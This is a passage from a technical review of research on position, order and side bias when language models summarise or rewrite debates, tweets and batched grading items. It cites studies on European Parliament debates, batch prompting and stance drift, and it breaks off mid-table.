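An older study, *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024), suggests that arranging the input in blocks can itself create a position effect. It used 25 sets of 90 tweets, each set on one topic. Each set had 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in language labeled in the dataset as Hispanic-aligned and 30 in language labeled as White-aligned. Seven models summarized each set in five sentences, once with the tweets in random order and three times with them grouped by dialect, each time with a different dialect first.

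With shuffled tweets, the summaries drew roughly evenly on all parts of the input. With grouped tweets, three of the seven models strongly favoured the start, and three others favoured it weakly. Olabisi and Agrawal also measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets and took the gap between the best and worst represented groups. The average gap was 0.04 for shuffled tweets and between 0.09 and 0.14 for grouped ones. But ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two other quality measures hardly changed, so an experimenter who checked only those would have missed the bias.

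The models differed greatly. Averaging the published similarity scores over the three dialects gives:

| Model | Group in first place | Group in second or third place | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

BART and PRIMERA, older models built for tasks like summarisation, both strongly favoured whichever group came first. Claude 3 Opus had almost no position effect, but in every arrangement it had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 between dialects, with White-aligned tweets represented best and African-American English worst. In a debate, this would be a side effect, meaning that the model favours one side regardless of the order.

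Part of the difference between grouped and shuffled input arises because a model that draws more on one part of its input will overrepresent one dialect when the tweets are grouped by dialect, but not when they are shuffled. Suppose a model takes half of its summary from the first third of the input and a quarter from each of the other thirds. If the tweets are grouped, the first dialect gets half the summary and the others get a quarter each. If they are shuffled, each dialect gets about a third, because all three are spread evenly through the input.

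That can't be the whole explanation, since the models showed no marked preference for early text when the tweets were shuffled. Olabisi and Agrawal suggest that models favour early texts only when those texts are written in a similar way. Perhaps a run of similar tweets sets a theme or vocabulary that the summary follows, much as Ma supposes the first article does, but neither study tested this.

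More recent work on long lists of opinions agrees with the shuffled result. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries represented comments at different places in lists of 500 and 1,000, and reports no consistent rise or fall with position for either GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-30B. The lists were apparently not sorted by opinion, so they don't test what happens when all of one camp's comments come first.

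In a debate, each side's argument is a single block with one author, one conclusion and usually one style, so anything the rewriter does differently at the start of its input affects only one side. Tweets can be shuffled because each stands by itself, but shuffling the sentences of two arguments would separate reasons from conclusions and make it unclear which side made each claim. Ma's articles also came in blocks, one for each stance, and a model from 2025 still favoured the first block.

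## European Parliament debates: which speakers the summary keeps

Ma's overviews drew on three articles at a time. A parliamentary debate contains many more texts, and its summary can leave out some speakers altogether. In *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) asked whether a speaker's place in the debate affects how well the summary represents them.

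The study used 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches, about 25 per debate. Five models summarised them: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarised each debate eight times, using varied methods, for a total of 2,000 summaries. An earlier version of the study used 93 debates and mostly older models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Mistral 7B and Phi-4).

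### Scoring each speaker separately

A debate summary has to report who said what. Most automatic scores compare the whole summary with the whole source, so they barely react when a summary attributes one speaker's view to another. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a toy debate between three speakers, in which ordinary scores miss a reversed position. The same thing can happen in an invented summary of a debate about Lake Tessel:

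> Ana supports a second filter because the first one reduced phosphorus. Ben opposes it because the pump keeps failing. Cleo wants a year of measurements first.

Swapping the names Ana and Ben reverses both speakers' positions. But the summary still contains the same 25 words, 23 of them in the same place. A count of shared words would not change, and BERTScore would probably change very little.

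Cunningham and colleagues therefore score each speaker separately. A second model reads only the summary and reconstructs what a named speaker contributed, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the speech, whereas in the earlier version it compared the reconstruction with a structured summary of the speech. Given the swapped summary, the model would describe Ana as opposing the filter and complaining about the pump, which has little in common with her speech.

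BERTScore recall falls when the summary leaves out something the speaker said, and precision falls when it attributes to them something they did not say. A swapped name lowers both, as when the summary credits Ana with Ben's point about the pump instead of her own about phosphorus.

Bias in which people a summary mentions is worth separating from bias in which people it invents, because a model can be fair in one and unfair in the other. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) found almost no gender bias in the people mentioned but did find bias in the people invented.

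Speakers who are missing from a summary need a special rule. The usual software gives an empty reconstruction zero for both precision and recall, but Cunningham and colleagues give it a precision of 1, since an empty text contains no false claims. This makes sense for one speaker but can distort averages. Suppose two parties have ten speakers each, and every speaker who appears in the summary has a precision of 0.8. If the summary leaves out half of one party's speakers, that party's average precision rises to 0.9, so the summary seems to report that party more accurately. A fair comparison of invented claims would include only the speakers who appear.

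The scores don't seem to depend much on which model does the reconstructing. In the earlier version, four models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, and the correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.74. But BERTScore still handles negation poorly, so the method is better at detecting missing or misattributed content than at detecting a flipped verdict.

### Early speakers and late speakers

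In flat summarising, the model reads the whole debate in one prompt and writes the summary directly. With this method, the Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones. GPT-5 showed only a small linear effect of speaking order. Speakers in the middle tended to be poorly represented, which fits the lost-in-the-middle results, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left many of them out entirely.

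To estimate the size of the effect, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model. Leaving out the terms for the summarising method, it is:

logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the predicted fidelity score, and logit(μ) is the natural logarithm of μ ÷ (1 − μ). Using the logit keeps predictions between 0 and 1. x is the speaker's place in the speaking order divided by the number of speeches, so it is close to 0 for the first speaker and 1 for the last. The squared term allows the curve to bend.

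For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the earlier version, the three coefficients were −0.700, −1.934 and 1.407. At the start of the debate, where x is 0, the logit is −0.700, which corresponds to a fidelity of 0.33. In the middle, where x is 0.5, the logit is −0.700 − 0.967 + 0.352 = −1.315, which gives 0.21. At the end, where x is 1, the logit is −1.227, which gives 0.23.

The newer Claude Sonnet 4 had a steeper curve under flat summarising, with a predicted fidelity of about 0.46 at the start of the debate, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. The 0.46 is the prediction at x = 0, which here means the start of the debate. In a separate regression on political parties, Cunningham and colleagues centred x so that 0 meant the middle. The first of 25 speakers has an x of 0.04, so the prediction for that speaker is slightly lower than 0.46.

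A fidelity of 0.46 is a BERTScore, apparently rescaled, so it does not mean that 46 per cent of a speaker's claims survived.

### Summarising in layers

Hierarchical summarising condenses parts of the source first and then summarises the results. In the one-level form, the model condenses each speech separately and then combines the condensed speeches. The two-level form adds a middle step, in which the model gathers the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from all the speakers and summarises each collection separately.

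Two-level summarising made Claude Sonnet 4's fidelity to speakers more even across positions, with predicted scores of about 0.38 at the start, 0.26 in the middle and 0.28 at the end. The gap between the start and the middle shrank from 0.29 to 0.12. But nearly half of that reduction came from a fall of 0.08 for the first speaker, and the rest came from a rise of 0.09 for the middle speaker.

The earlier version of the study shows how much the cost of evenness can vary. Its default method was already one-level, since the model condensed each speech before writing the summary. Its published coefficients give these predictions for the start, middle and end of a debate:

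| Model | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12, 0.08, 0.22 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |

With GPT-4.1, speakers at all three points gained from the second level. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of them did, and the gap shrank only because the first speaker lost the most. With Phi-4, the speakers became almost perfectly even, mainly because the last speaker now fared as badly as the others. An experimenter who looked only at the gap between speakers would count all three results as successes.

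In the newer version, one level alone even strengthened the preference of Phi-4 and Gemma 3 for late speakers. The order of the speeches can't affect the first step, where the model condenses them one by one, but the model still reads the condensed speeches in sequence when it combines them. A two-sided rewriter that took notes on each side separately, then wrote both rewrites in one pass, would have the same weakness.

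The benefit of layers may also depend on the structure of the source. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) divided long documents into blocks of 1,500 words, summarised each block and then summarised the summaries. This worked very well on scientific papers, perhaps because they already have clear sections. Cunningham and colleagues supply the structure themselves, with headings for issues, positions, arguments and proposals. A debate rewriter could use similar headings, but they suit some arguments better than others. For example, Side B's case about Lake Tessel is mostly objections and contains no proposals.

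### Asking for equal attention

The simplest remedy, telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary", did not change the order bias in the newer version of the study.

The results of the earlier version are more mixed. The instruction raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average fidelity from 0.239 to 0.258, but the coefficients suggest that early speakers benefited. Predicted fidelity rose from 0.33 to 0.37 at the start, stayed at 0.21 in the middle and fell from 0.23 to 0.21 at the end. GPT-4.1's average fidelity rose more, from 0.250 to 0.313, and its middle speakers gained the most, rising from 0.20 to 0.29. However, the last speaker fell slightly further behind the first. The instruction had almost no effect on Mistral and Phi-4.

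Both larger models also wrote somewhat longer summaries when given the instruction. They may have responded to the request for equal attention partly by adding detail overall, which doesn't necessarily close the gap between speakers. Ma's prompt also asked for fair representation of all sides, and the first article still had an advantage. Telling a rewriter to treat both sides equally is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in both orders.

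### Parties and objections

Cunningham and colleagues also compared party groups while holding speaking order constant, and found that the Claude models represented left-of-centre speakers more fully than others. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries kept more of what these speakers had said. In debate-rewriting terms, this is an effect of side, and it occurred alongside the position effect.

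Phi-4 showed a similar preference, but only with hierarchical summarising. Its flat summaries left out so many speakers from the middle of the debate that they showed no measurable difference between parties. Reducing a position effect can therefore reveal an existing preference for one side, so experimenters should measure that preference again after reducing the position effect.

Fidelity was also lower for speakers of languages with little training text, whether the models worked from the original speeches or from the Parliament's official English translations. This effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order, and hierarchical summarising did not remove it.

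Left-of-centre speakers may give speeches that are easier to summarise, so the party result does not prove that the models prefer left-wing views. Holding speaking order constant does not rule out this explanation. Steen and Markert show how misleading such comparisons can be. In two collections of news stories, 62 and 74 per cent of the gendered words were male, so even a program that picked three sentences at random looked biased when compared with an equal split. Even after correcting for the share of male words in the source, a program that only varied the length of its summary by topic scored as more biased than one built to favour men in sports stories and women in family stories.

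They changed the names, pronouns and titles in a story and left the rest alone, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from gender. A similar test for parliament could attach different party labels to the same speech. This would show whether the label affects the summary, but not whether the model favours certain arguments, because changing the arguments changes the speech.

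Summaries can also favour a proposal over the objections to it. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) linked the arguments in a debate to the provisions they supported or attacked. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower.

Suppose one argument supports a provision and two attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. The two attacks combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. This exceeds the support by 0.16, so the provision's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.42. If a summary drops both attacks, the strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, which makes a slightly opposed provision seem supported.

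This happened on a larger scale in one of the two debates they examined. A provision on continuing a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in the summary by the smaller Claude Haiku, which kept three arguments for the provision and only one against. BERTScore did not reveal the shift, since all four summaries of the two debates scored between 0.82 and 0.84.

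These figures are rough because Claude Haiku also labelled which arguments supported or attacked others, and its labels matched human ones only 68 per cent of the time on a test set. The experiment also did not vary the order of the speeches. But if a rewriter also tends to drop objections, it will disadvantage the side that relies on them, whichever side comes first.

### From 25 speakers to two sides

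Speaking order in a real parliament isn't random. In two debates in January 2025, the European Parliament tried a looser format and did not publish the list of speakers in advance (De La Feld, 2025, *EU Parliament will test new rules to combat absenteeism in the chamber*). Even then, speakers for the political groups went first and other members followed in no particular order, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs differ in their assessment of new debate rules*.

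If early speakers usually represent whole groups, their speeches may be more general and easier to summarise. Later speakers may repeat points that the summary has already credited to someone else. Either could account for part of Claude Sonnet 4's high score at the start, including some of the advantage that remained with two-level summarising. But the Claude models and Phi-4 favoured opposite ends of the same debates, and that difference must come from the models rather than the speeches.

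Randomly reordering the speeches would separate the effect of a speech's position from the effect of its content, but some replies would then come before the remarks they answer. Two opening arguments written at the same time can be reordered without this problem, because neither replies to the other.

The size of the effect does not carry over to a model that rewrites both sides of a debate. Each summary here had to cover about 25 speakers, and in the earlier version the summaries were only 11 to 36 per cent as long as the condensed speeches the models worked from. When each side gets its own rewrite, neither can be left out entirely, although either can still lose claims. The fitted curve cannot predict the result for two speakers either, because its formula would place them at 0.5 and 1, the middle and end of a debate, with nobody at the start.

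The study also leaves open whether the effect arises when the model reads the debate or when it writes the summary. The regression includes each speaker's place in the debate but not their place in the summary, so, like Ma's experiment, it can't separate the effects of input and output position.

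## Many items graded in one prompt: the influence of neighbours and of earlier output

Unlike the parliamentary summaries, grading experiments can separate the effect of what a model reads from the effect of what it writes. Because a grade is a single digit, researchers can stop a model partway through a list of grades, edit what it has read or written so far, and see whether the next grade changes.

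Developers often put many items in one prompt to pay for the instructions only once. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, cut the cost of answering questions to as little as a fifth by putting six in each prompt. Batching relies on the assumption that an item gets the same answer in a batch as it would alone, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested in *Judged in Company*.

A grader is separable if the grade it gives an item does not depend on the item's slot (its place in the batch), its membership (the set of other items that share the prompt) or the order (the sequence in which those other items appear).

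Xie and Alanwar tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, marking students' short answers to science questions, and predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Each task had 2,000 items. The models graded every item alone and then in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided three times so that each appeared in three different batches. For every batch, the model wrote a list with one digit per item. Xie and Alanwar then reduced each digit to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a student's answer was fully correct.

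In one case, a student wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies in its range of tolerance, and a human marked the answer correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when it graded the answer alone. In two random batches, the model marked the same answer partly correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third it marked the answer correct.

Moving an item to a new random batch changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions about harm and student answers. Any edit to a prompt can change some decisions, but renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4 per cent. Decisions made with high confidence when an item was graded alone were more stable, but they still changed between batches 6 to 21 per cent of the time.

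Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6 to 15 per cent of their decisions. Larger models did not reliably change fewer decisions. Qwen3-32B, for example, changed about as many decisions about harm as Qwen3-8B. How clear-cut the task was made more difference than model size. On star ratings, the five smaller models changed only 3 to 4 per cent of decisions.

A standard accuracy check would have missed most of this. AUROC is roughly the probability that a grader ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models on harm and student answers, it differed by only −0.033 to +0.010 between single and batched grading. Batching can correct some errors while introducing others, which leaves the total about the same:

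share of decisions that differ = errors in run 1 + errors in run 2 − 2 × errors in both runs

The same calculation applies to claims in a rewrite. Suppose a rewriter drops 20 per cent of a side's claims whether that side comes first or second, but only 12 per cent are missing both times. Recall is 0.80 in either order, yet 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16 per cent of the claims survive in only one order. An experimenter who compared only recall scores would find no position effect, even if the judge read the claim about the idle pump in one order and the claim about the cold July in the other.

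### Slot, membership and order

To find out which part of the context mattered, Xie and Alanwar changed some parts and kept others. For Qwen3-8B on harm, the results were:

| Change to the batch | New order | New slot | New neighbours | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the others | Yes | No | No | 9.3 |
| Reorder the whole batch | Yes | Yes | No | 12.8 |
| Replace the neighbours | Yes | No | Yes | 13.0 |
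| Draw a new random batch | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14.9 |

Reordering a batch changes only the order of its items, while drawing a new random batch also changes which items appear together. The 2.1-point difference between the two is therefore the main effect of batch membership, and accounts for about a seventh of the changes. Across the five models and the two harder tasks, order alone accounted for 62 to 80 per cent of changed decisions.

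Even a weak influence can change many decisions. Xie and Alanwar treat each decision as a hidden score that either passes a threshold or doesn't. If the threshold is at the median and the context contributes a small share D of the variance in scores, then approximately:

share of decisions that change = √(2D) ÷ π

About 4.5 per cent of decisions change when D is 1 per cent, and about 14 per cent change when D is 10 per cent. Because the share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of D, making the context's contribution ten times smaller removes only about two-thirds of the changes. A rewriter also makes many yes-or-no decisions about whether to keep each claim. The context could most easily change the borderline ones, such as whether to keep Side B's concession that the filter may have helped a little.

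Decisions about the first item were unusually stable. When most of the other items changed places, 4.0 per cent of decisions about the first item changed, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 per cent for items in the 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th places. One likely reason is that the model grades the first item before it has written any other grade. The model also reads the first item before the rest, so under the causal mask its representation of that item's text can't depend on the neighbours. This stability doesn't mean the grades are accurate, since the model could give the same wrong grade every time.

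### Separating what the model read from what it wrote

When a model grades the 13th item in a batch of 25, its context holds 24 other texts and the 12 grades it has already written. Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other texts the text channel and the influence of the earlier grades the verdict channel. When a model rewrites both sides of a debate in one prompt, the opponent's original belongs to the text channel, and the finished first rewrite takes the place of the earlier grades.

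To separate the influence of earlier grades from that of the neighbours' texts, they placed 200 items per task in the 13th slot in one run and in the last slot in another. They stopped the model just before it graded each of these items, replaced part of the context with material from another batch, and checked whether the decision changed. On the two harder tasks, replacing only the earlier grades changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9 to 26 per cent, so both matter to a similar degree.

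These figures may overstate each channel's effect in normal use, because replacing only one leaves grades that don't match the texts. Replacing both, which restores the match, changed 9 to 22 per cent of decisions. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, this was fewer than either replacement changed alone.

The values of the earlier grades also matter. When Xie and Alanwar lowered all of them by one level, where possible, between 8 and 54 per cent of decisions changed, depending on the model and task. Only 2 to 12 per cent changed when they instead inserted the grades the model had given the same neighbours when grading each one alone.

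Another edit left the item in its place in the input but had the model grade it first. This changed 6 to 22 per cent of decisions. The item had not moved, so the difference came from grading it earlier, with no other grades written before it. The debate equivalent is to have the model read Side A first but rewrite Side B first.

Neighbouring texts can change a decision even when there are no earlier grades. Xie and Alanwar also tested a closed moderation model that gives a separate answer for each comment but has all the comments in a shared context. Putting 16 Chinese comments in a request instead of one changed 9.2 and 10.7 per cent of decisions on two test sets, compared with 1.7 and 1.5 per cent between repeated runs of the same batches. By analogy, Side B's text could affect Side A's rewrite even if the model writes Side A's first.

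### Voting over permutations

*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) proposes countering order effects by having the model grade the same batch several times in different orders and giving each item its most frequent answer. In one example, the model had to decide from a passage whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament. It answered yes when the question came 1st, 6th and 12th in the batch and no when it came 4th and 8th, so the final answer was yes.

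GPT-4 answered 320 yes-or-no questions in batches of 64 with 72.8 per cent accuracy. Voting over nine orders of the questions raised this to 86.3 per cent, still below the 90.6 per cent it scored when it answered questions one at a time. In batches of 32, voting raised its accuracy from 87.8 to 90.9 per cent, about the same as when it answered them one at a time.

Voting averages over an item's slot and the order of its neighbours, but the neighbours are the same in every round, so if they make a comment look milder in every order, the vote will keep that error. To measure how much of this error remains, Xie and Alanwar randomly divided the items into batches in two different ways and graded each batch nine times, in a different order each time. After majority votes over the nine orders, 52 to 60 per cent of the disagreements between the two divisions remained.

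Some of the remaining disagreement comes from voting itself, which removes noise slowly because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold, and membership explains the rest. The statistical model predicts that nine rounds would leave 42 to 45 per cent of disagreements even if membership had no main effect. With unlimited rounds, it predicts that the two divisions would still disagree on 4.5 to 8.9 per cent of items.

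Giving an item new neighbours in every round would also average out the effect of which items share its batch, but it doesn't recover the grade the item gets alone. The majority decision over fifteen random batches differed from the single-item decision for 8.4 to 17.8 per cent of items, compared with 10.9 to 19.8 per cent for one batch. Some of this disagreement comes from a general change in strictness. For example, Gemma-4 flagged 49 per cent of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31 per cent in batches. But overall, 82 per cent of the disagreement remained after the threshold was adjusted to give the same number of positive decisions, so most of it is specific to particular items.

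Grading items one at a time isn't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority decision from batched grading matched the human label on more than half of the items where it differed from the single-item decision. A rewriting experiment has a clearer standard, because researchers can compare each rewrite with its original to see whether including other items in the prompt helped or harmed it.

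### Two arguments as a batch of two

The smallest batches Xie and Alanwar tested had five items. In these, 9 to 16 per cent of decisions differed from single-item grading, compared with 12 to 23 per cent in batches of fifty. The effect evidently doesn't need many neighbours, although its size with only one can only be inferred.

In a batch of two, each item has only one neighbour, so the order of neighbours, which caused most of the changes in batches of 25, can't vary. Batch membership is also fixed, because Side A is always paired with Side B. Slot still varies, because Side A can come first or second.

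Swapping the sides therefore covers every possible permutation and balances position completely. But like voting over permutations, it leaves the company effect in place. The invented scores from the Lake Tessel debate show why this matters, with one more invented figure for Side B's recall when the model rewrites it alone:

| | Recall alone | Average recall over both orders | Company effect |
|---|---|---|---|
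| Side A | 0.92 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Side B | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |

A side-swap test finds a gap of 0.10 between the sides, but the gap is 0.15 when the model rewrites each side alone. Rewriting both sides in one prompt harmed Side A more than Side B, which hid a third of the gap. With other numbers, it could create a gap between two sides that the model rewrites equally well alone. More swapping won't reveal this effect, but comparing each side's rewrite from the shared prompt with its rewrite made alone will.

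In the usual format, only Side B's original text can influence Side A's rewrite, but both Side A's original text and its rewrite can influence Side B's rewrite. If rewriting resembles grading, Side B's rewrite should therefore depend more on the opposing side, though it won't necessarily be worse.

Earlier output could have a much stronger influence in rewriting than in grading, because a finished rewrite is a whole text rather than a single digit. But the rewriter also has Side B's original and instructions to keep every claim, which could limit that influence. The star-rating results suggest that context matters less when the correct output is clear.

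The opposing argument is also an unusual neighbour, because it addresses the same question and reaches the opposite conclusion. Results on similar neighbours are mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that grouping similar questions was no better than random grouping, and it lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 70.4 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Feng, Hong and Zhang (2024), in *Auto-Demo Prompting*, found that grouping similar items helped when the model repeated each question before answering it. Neither experiment paired opposing arguments.

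### One answer from many texts

A grader writes a separate answer for each item, but in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked for one answer based on all the items. They gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels applied to most of them, for example whether more were positive or negative. One label applied to 1,100 texts and the other to 900. A model that judged each text independently with 90 per cent accuracy, and then counted correctly, would choose the wrong label about once in a billion attempts.

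Yet all fifteen models were sensitive to order. Chen and colleagues arranged the same texts in seven patterns, including some with the whole majority first, in the middle or last. Each model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst patterns. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average accuracy of 81.7 per cent, had a gap of 40 points. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and over half did worst when it came in the middle. The gaps are rough estimates because most patterns had no more than 30 runs per model, and choosing the best and worst of seven patterns exaggerates the difference.

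The models seem to have taken shortcuts. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72 per cent of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. Prompts that stressed processing every text or suggested counting in groups did not consistently help.

A model has less room to take this shortcut with two arguments. When there were only 100 or 200 texts, nearly all of them appeared in the reasoning traces. But putting the majority first still gave it an advantage with 100 texts, so a model may mention everything and still give the start too much weight. This matters more for a single overview of both sides, like those Ma studied, than for two separate rewrites.

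### Whether later output gets poorer

A rewriter might also write its second text less carefully than its first, or make it shorter, just because it comes later. The batching experiments offer only indirect evidence on this, since their outputs are mostly short answers or labels, and they measure correctness rather than how much of a long text a rewrite keeps.

Cheng and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI model, usually became less accurate as they added questions to the prompt. On four of five datasets, accuracy dropped markedly at six questions. It fell most steeply when the inputs were long. They suspected that mistakes in earlier answers spread to later ones, but a lower average for the whole batch doesn't show that the later answers were worse. They also cautioned that batching may not suit tasks with long outputs, such as writing stories, because the savings come from shared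 input. They did not test whether later stories were worse.

Earlier output can also help. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeat each question before answering it, so that each question and answer could serve as an example for the next. In most of their experiments, this was more accurate than ordinary batching. On school maths problems in batches of 16, GPT-4o scored 95.7 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent when it solved them one at a time. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the examples, but repeating a question also puts it next to its answer, which could help even if the earlier answers did nothing. In a rewriter, Side A's rewrite could provide an example of the right style, but it wouldn't bring Side B's original any closer to Side B's rewrite.

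A model's earlier output can also affect what it later omits. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) asked models to list sets from memory, such as the 16 German states. Gemma-3 12B usually lists all 16 in alphabetical order, but when the researchers started its answer with nine states in random order, it tended to leave out Bremen. Across 37 topics, models produced more complete and accurate lists when the answer began with the usual first item than when it began with shuffled items. A model rewriting a debate has the source text in its prompt, so this kind of omission should be less likely. Still, the structure of the first rewrite might lead the model to omit points from the second that don't fit that structure.

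The video summaries by Xu and colleagues are closer to rewriting, because each model wrote a separate text for each video in one response. The two models favoured opposite positions on household videos, which is evidence against a general decline in later output. But each video's input and output positions changed together, so a bias in reading could have hidden or exaggerated a decline in writing.

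## Arguments rewritten one at a time: what changes without any order

Batching can change a grade because other items share the prompt. But a model also changes an argument it rewrites alone, with no opposing argument in the context. A model that rewrites both sides would presumably make similar changes in either order. If those changes harm one side more than the other, the difference is an effect of side rather than order.

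### Fewer sentences, and fewer conditions

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six open-weight models to improve argumentative texts, then compared the rewrites with the originals on 57 measures, from word length to persuasiveness. The texts were 89 short arguments of about four sentences (in English and German), 402 student essays of about 17 sentences, and three successive drafts of 86 longer essays. The two smallest models wrote barely legible text, so Huber and Niklaus left them out. Their most detailed results come from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which saw three examples of improvements in its prompt:

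| Average change per text | Short arguments | Student essays | Longer essays, first draft | Longer essays, third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +40% | −5% | −25% | −37% |
| Sentence merges | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Sentences deleted | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Premises | −0.1 | −2.5 | −4.9 | −8.9 |
| Claims | +1.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Non-argumentative sentences | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 |

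The count of premises, or reasons offered for a claim, fell by nearly nine. A classifier made the count by giving each sentence one label, and it was right about 77 per cent of the time. When the model merges two premises into one sentence, the count falls by one even if both are still there. The model deleted less than one sentence per text on average, so merging probably explains most of the fall.

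Merging can still lose detail. In the longer essays, the rewritten sentences had 13 to 17 per cent fewer words on average than the originals, although the words were longer. In the student and longer essays, a parser that labels how parts of a text relate found 78 to 87 per cent fewer conditions ("if the summer is cold, …") and 55 to 70 per cent fewer explanations. Its labels are right only about 58 per cent of the time, so these figures are rough, but the rewriting could weaken a debater's case if it depends on conditions.

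Tone moved slightly towards neutral. On a scale from −1 to +1, average sentiment fell from 0.13 to 0.11.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that rewriting did not change the meaning of the texts. They read ten rewrites per dataset closely and noticed that when an original cited sources, the model sometimes invented more. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached the opposite conclusion using human essays from 2021. Even when they gave models expert feedback and asked only for grammar edits, the revisions significantly altered the meaning.

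A model told to "improve" an argument has more freedom than one told to keep every claim, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to a debate rewriter. A more worrying result is that longer texts had more merges (a correlation of 0.64) and somewhat more deletions (0.27). If one debater writes twice as much as the other, the rewriter may compress the longer side more, whether it comes first or second, and a common word limit would make this worse.

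### Politeness at the expense of content

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) encountered a conflict between tone and fidelity in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. They trained a small LLaMA model to rewrite hostile or careless arguments from online discussions, using a weighted sum of two scores as the reward, one for similarity to the original and one for appropriateness.

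When the model was trained only for appropriateness, 96 per cent of its rewrites passed an automatic check for it, but their similarity to the originals (rescaled BERTScore) was only 0.25. When training gave more weight to similarity, the similarity score rose to 0.81, but only 37 per cent of the rewrites passed. People who ranked six versions of each argument, one of them written by a human, most often put the version trained only for appropriateness first. They put the most similar version last 52 per cent of the time. Readers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to fidelity, and a developer who tuned a debate rewriter on them could reward rewrites that lose content.

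In rare cases, the rewrites reversed or neutralised the argument's position, for instance by changing "not" to "is" or by adding counterarguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues saw this particularly in short arguments. A heated argument also needs more editing than a calm one, so Side B in the Lake Tessel debate was at greater risk than Side A from the start.

### How often a position survives

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model reads an argument as expressing a different stance from the one it was written for. The study used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A model wrote an argument of at most 100 words for a given stance, then the same model read the argument in a separate call and chose the stance it expressed. The study repeated this 100 times for each combination.

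The stance preservation rate is the average, over the five stances, of the probability that the second call recovers the stance given to the first. For GPT-5.4 it was:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

The terms run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", with "neutral" in the middle. None of the nine models scored above 0.7, and random guessing would score 0.2. GPT-5.4 nearly always preserved strong stances but rarely preserved moderate ones. It turned 78 per cent of "agree" into "agree strongly" and 86 per cent of "disagree" into "disagree strongly".

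Complete reversals were less common, but some models reversed one side far more often than the other. These are the percentages of arguments that ended up on the opposite side:

| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 28.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 34.0 |

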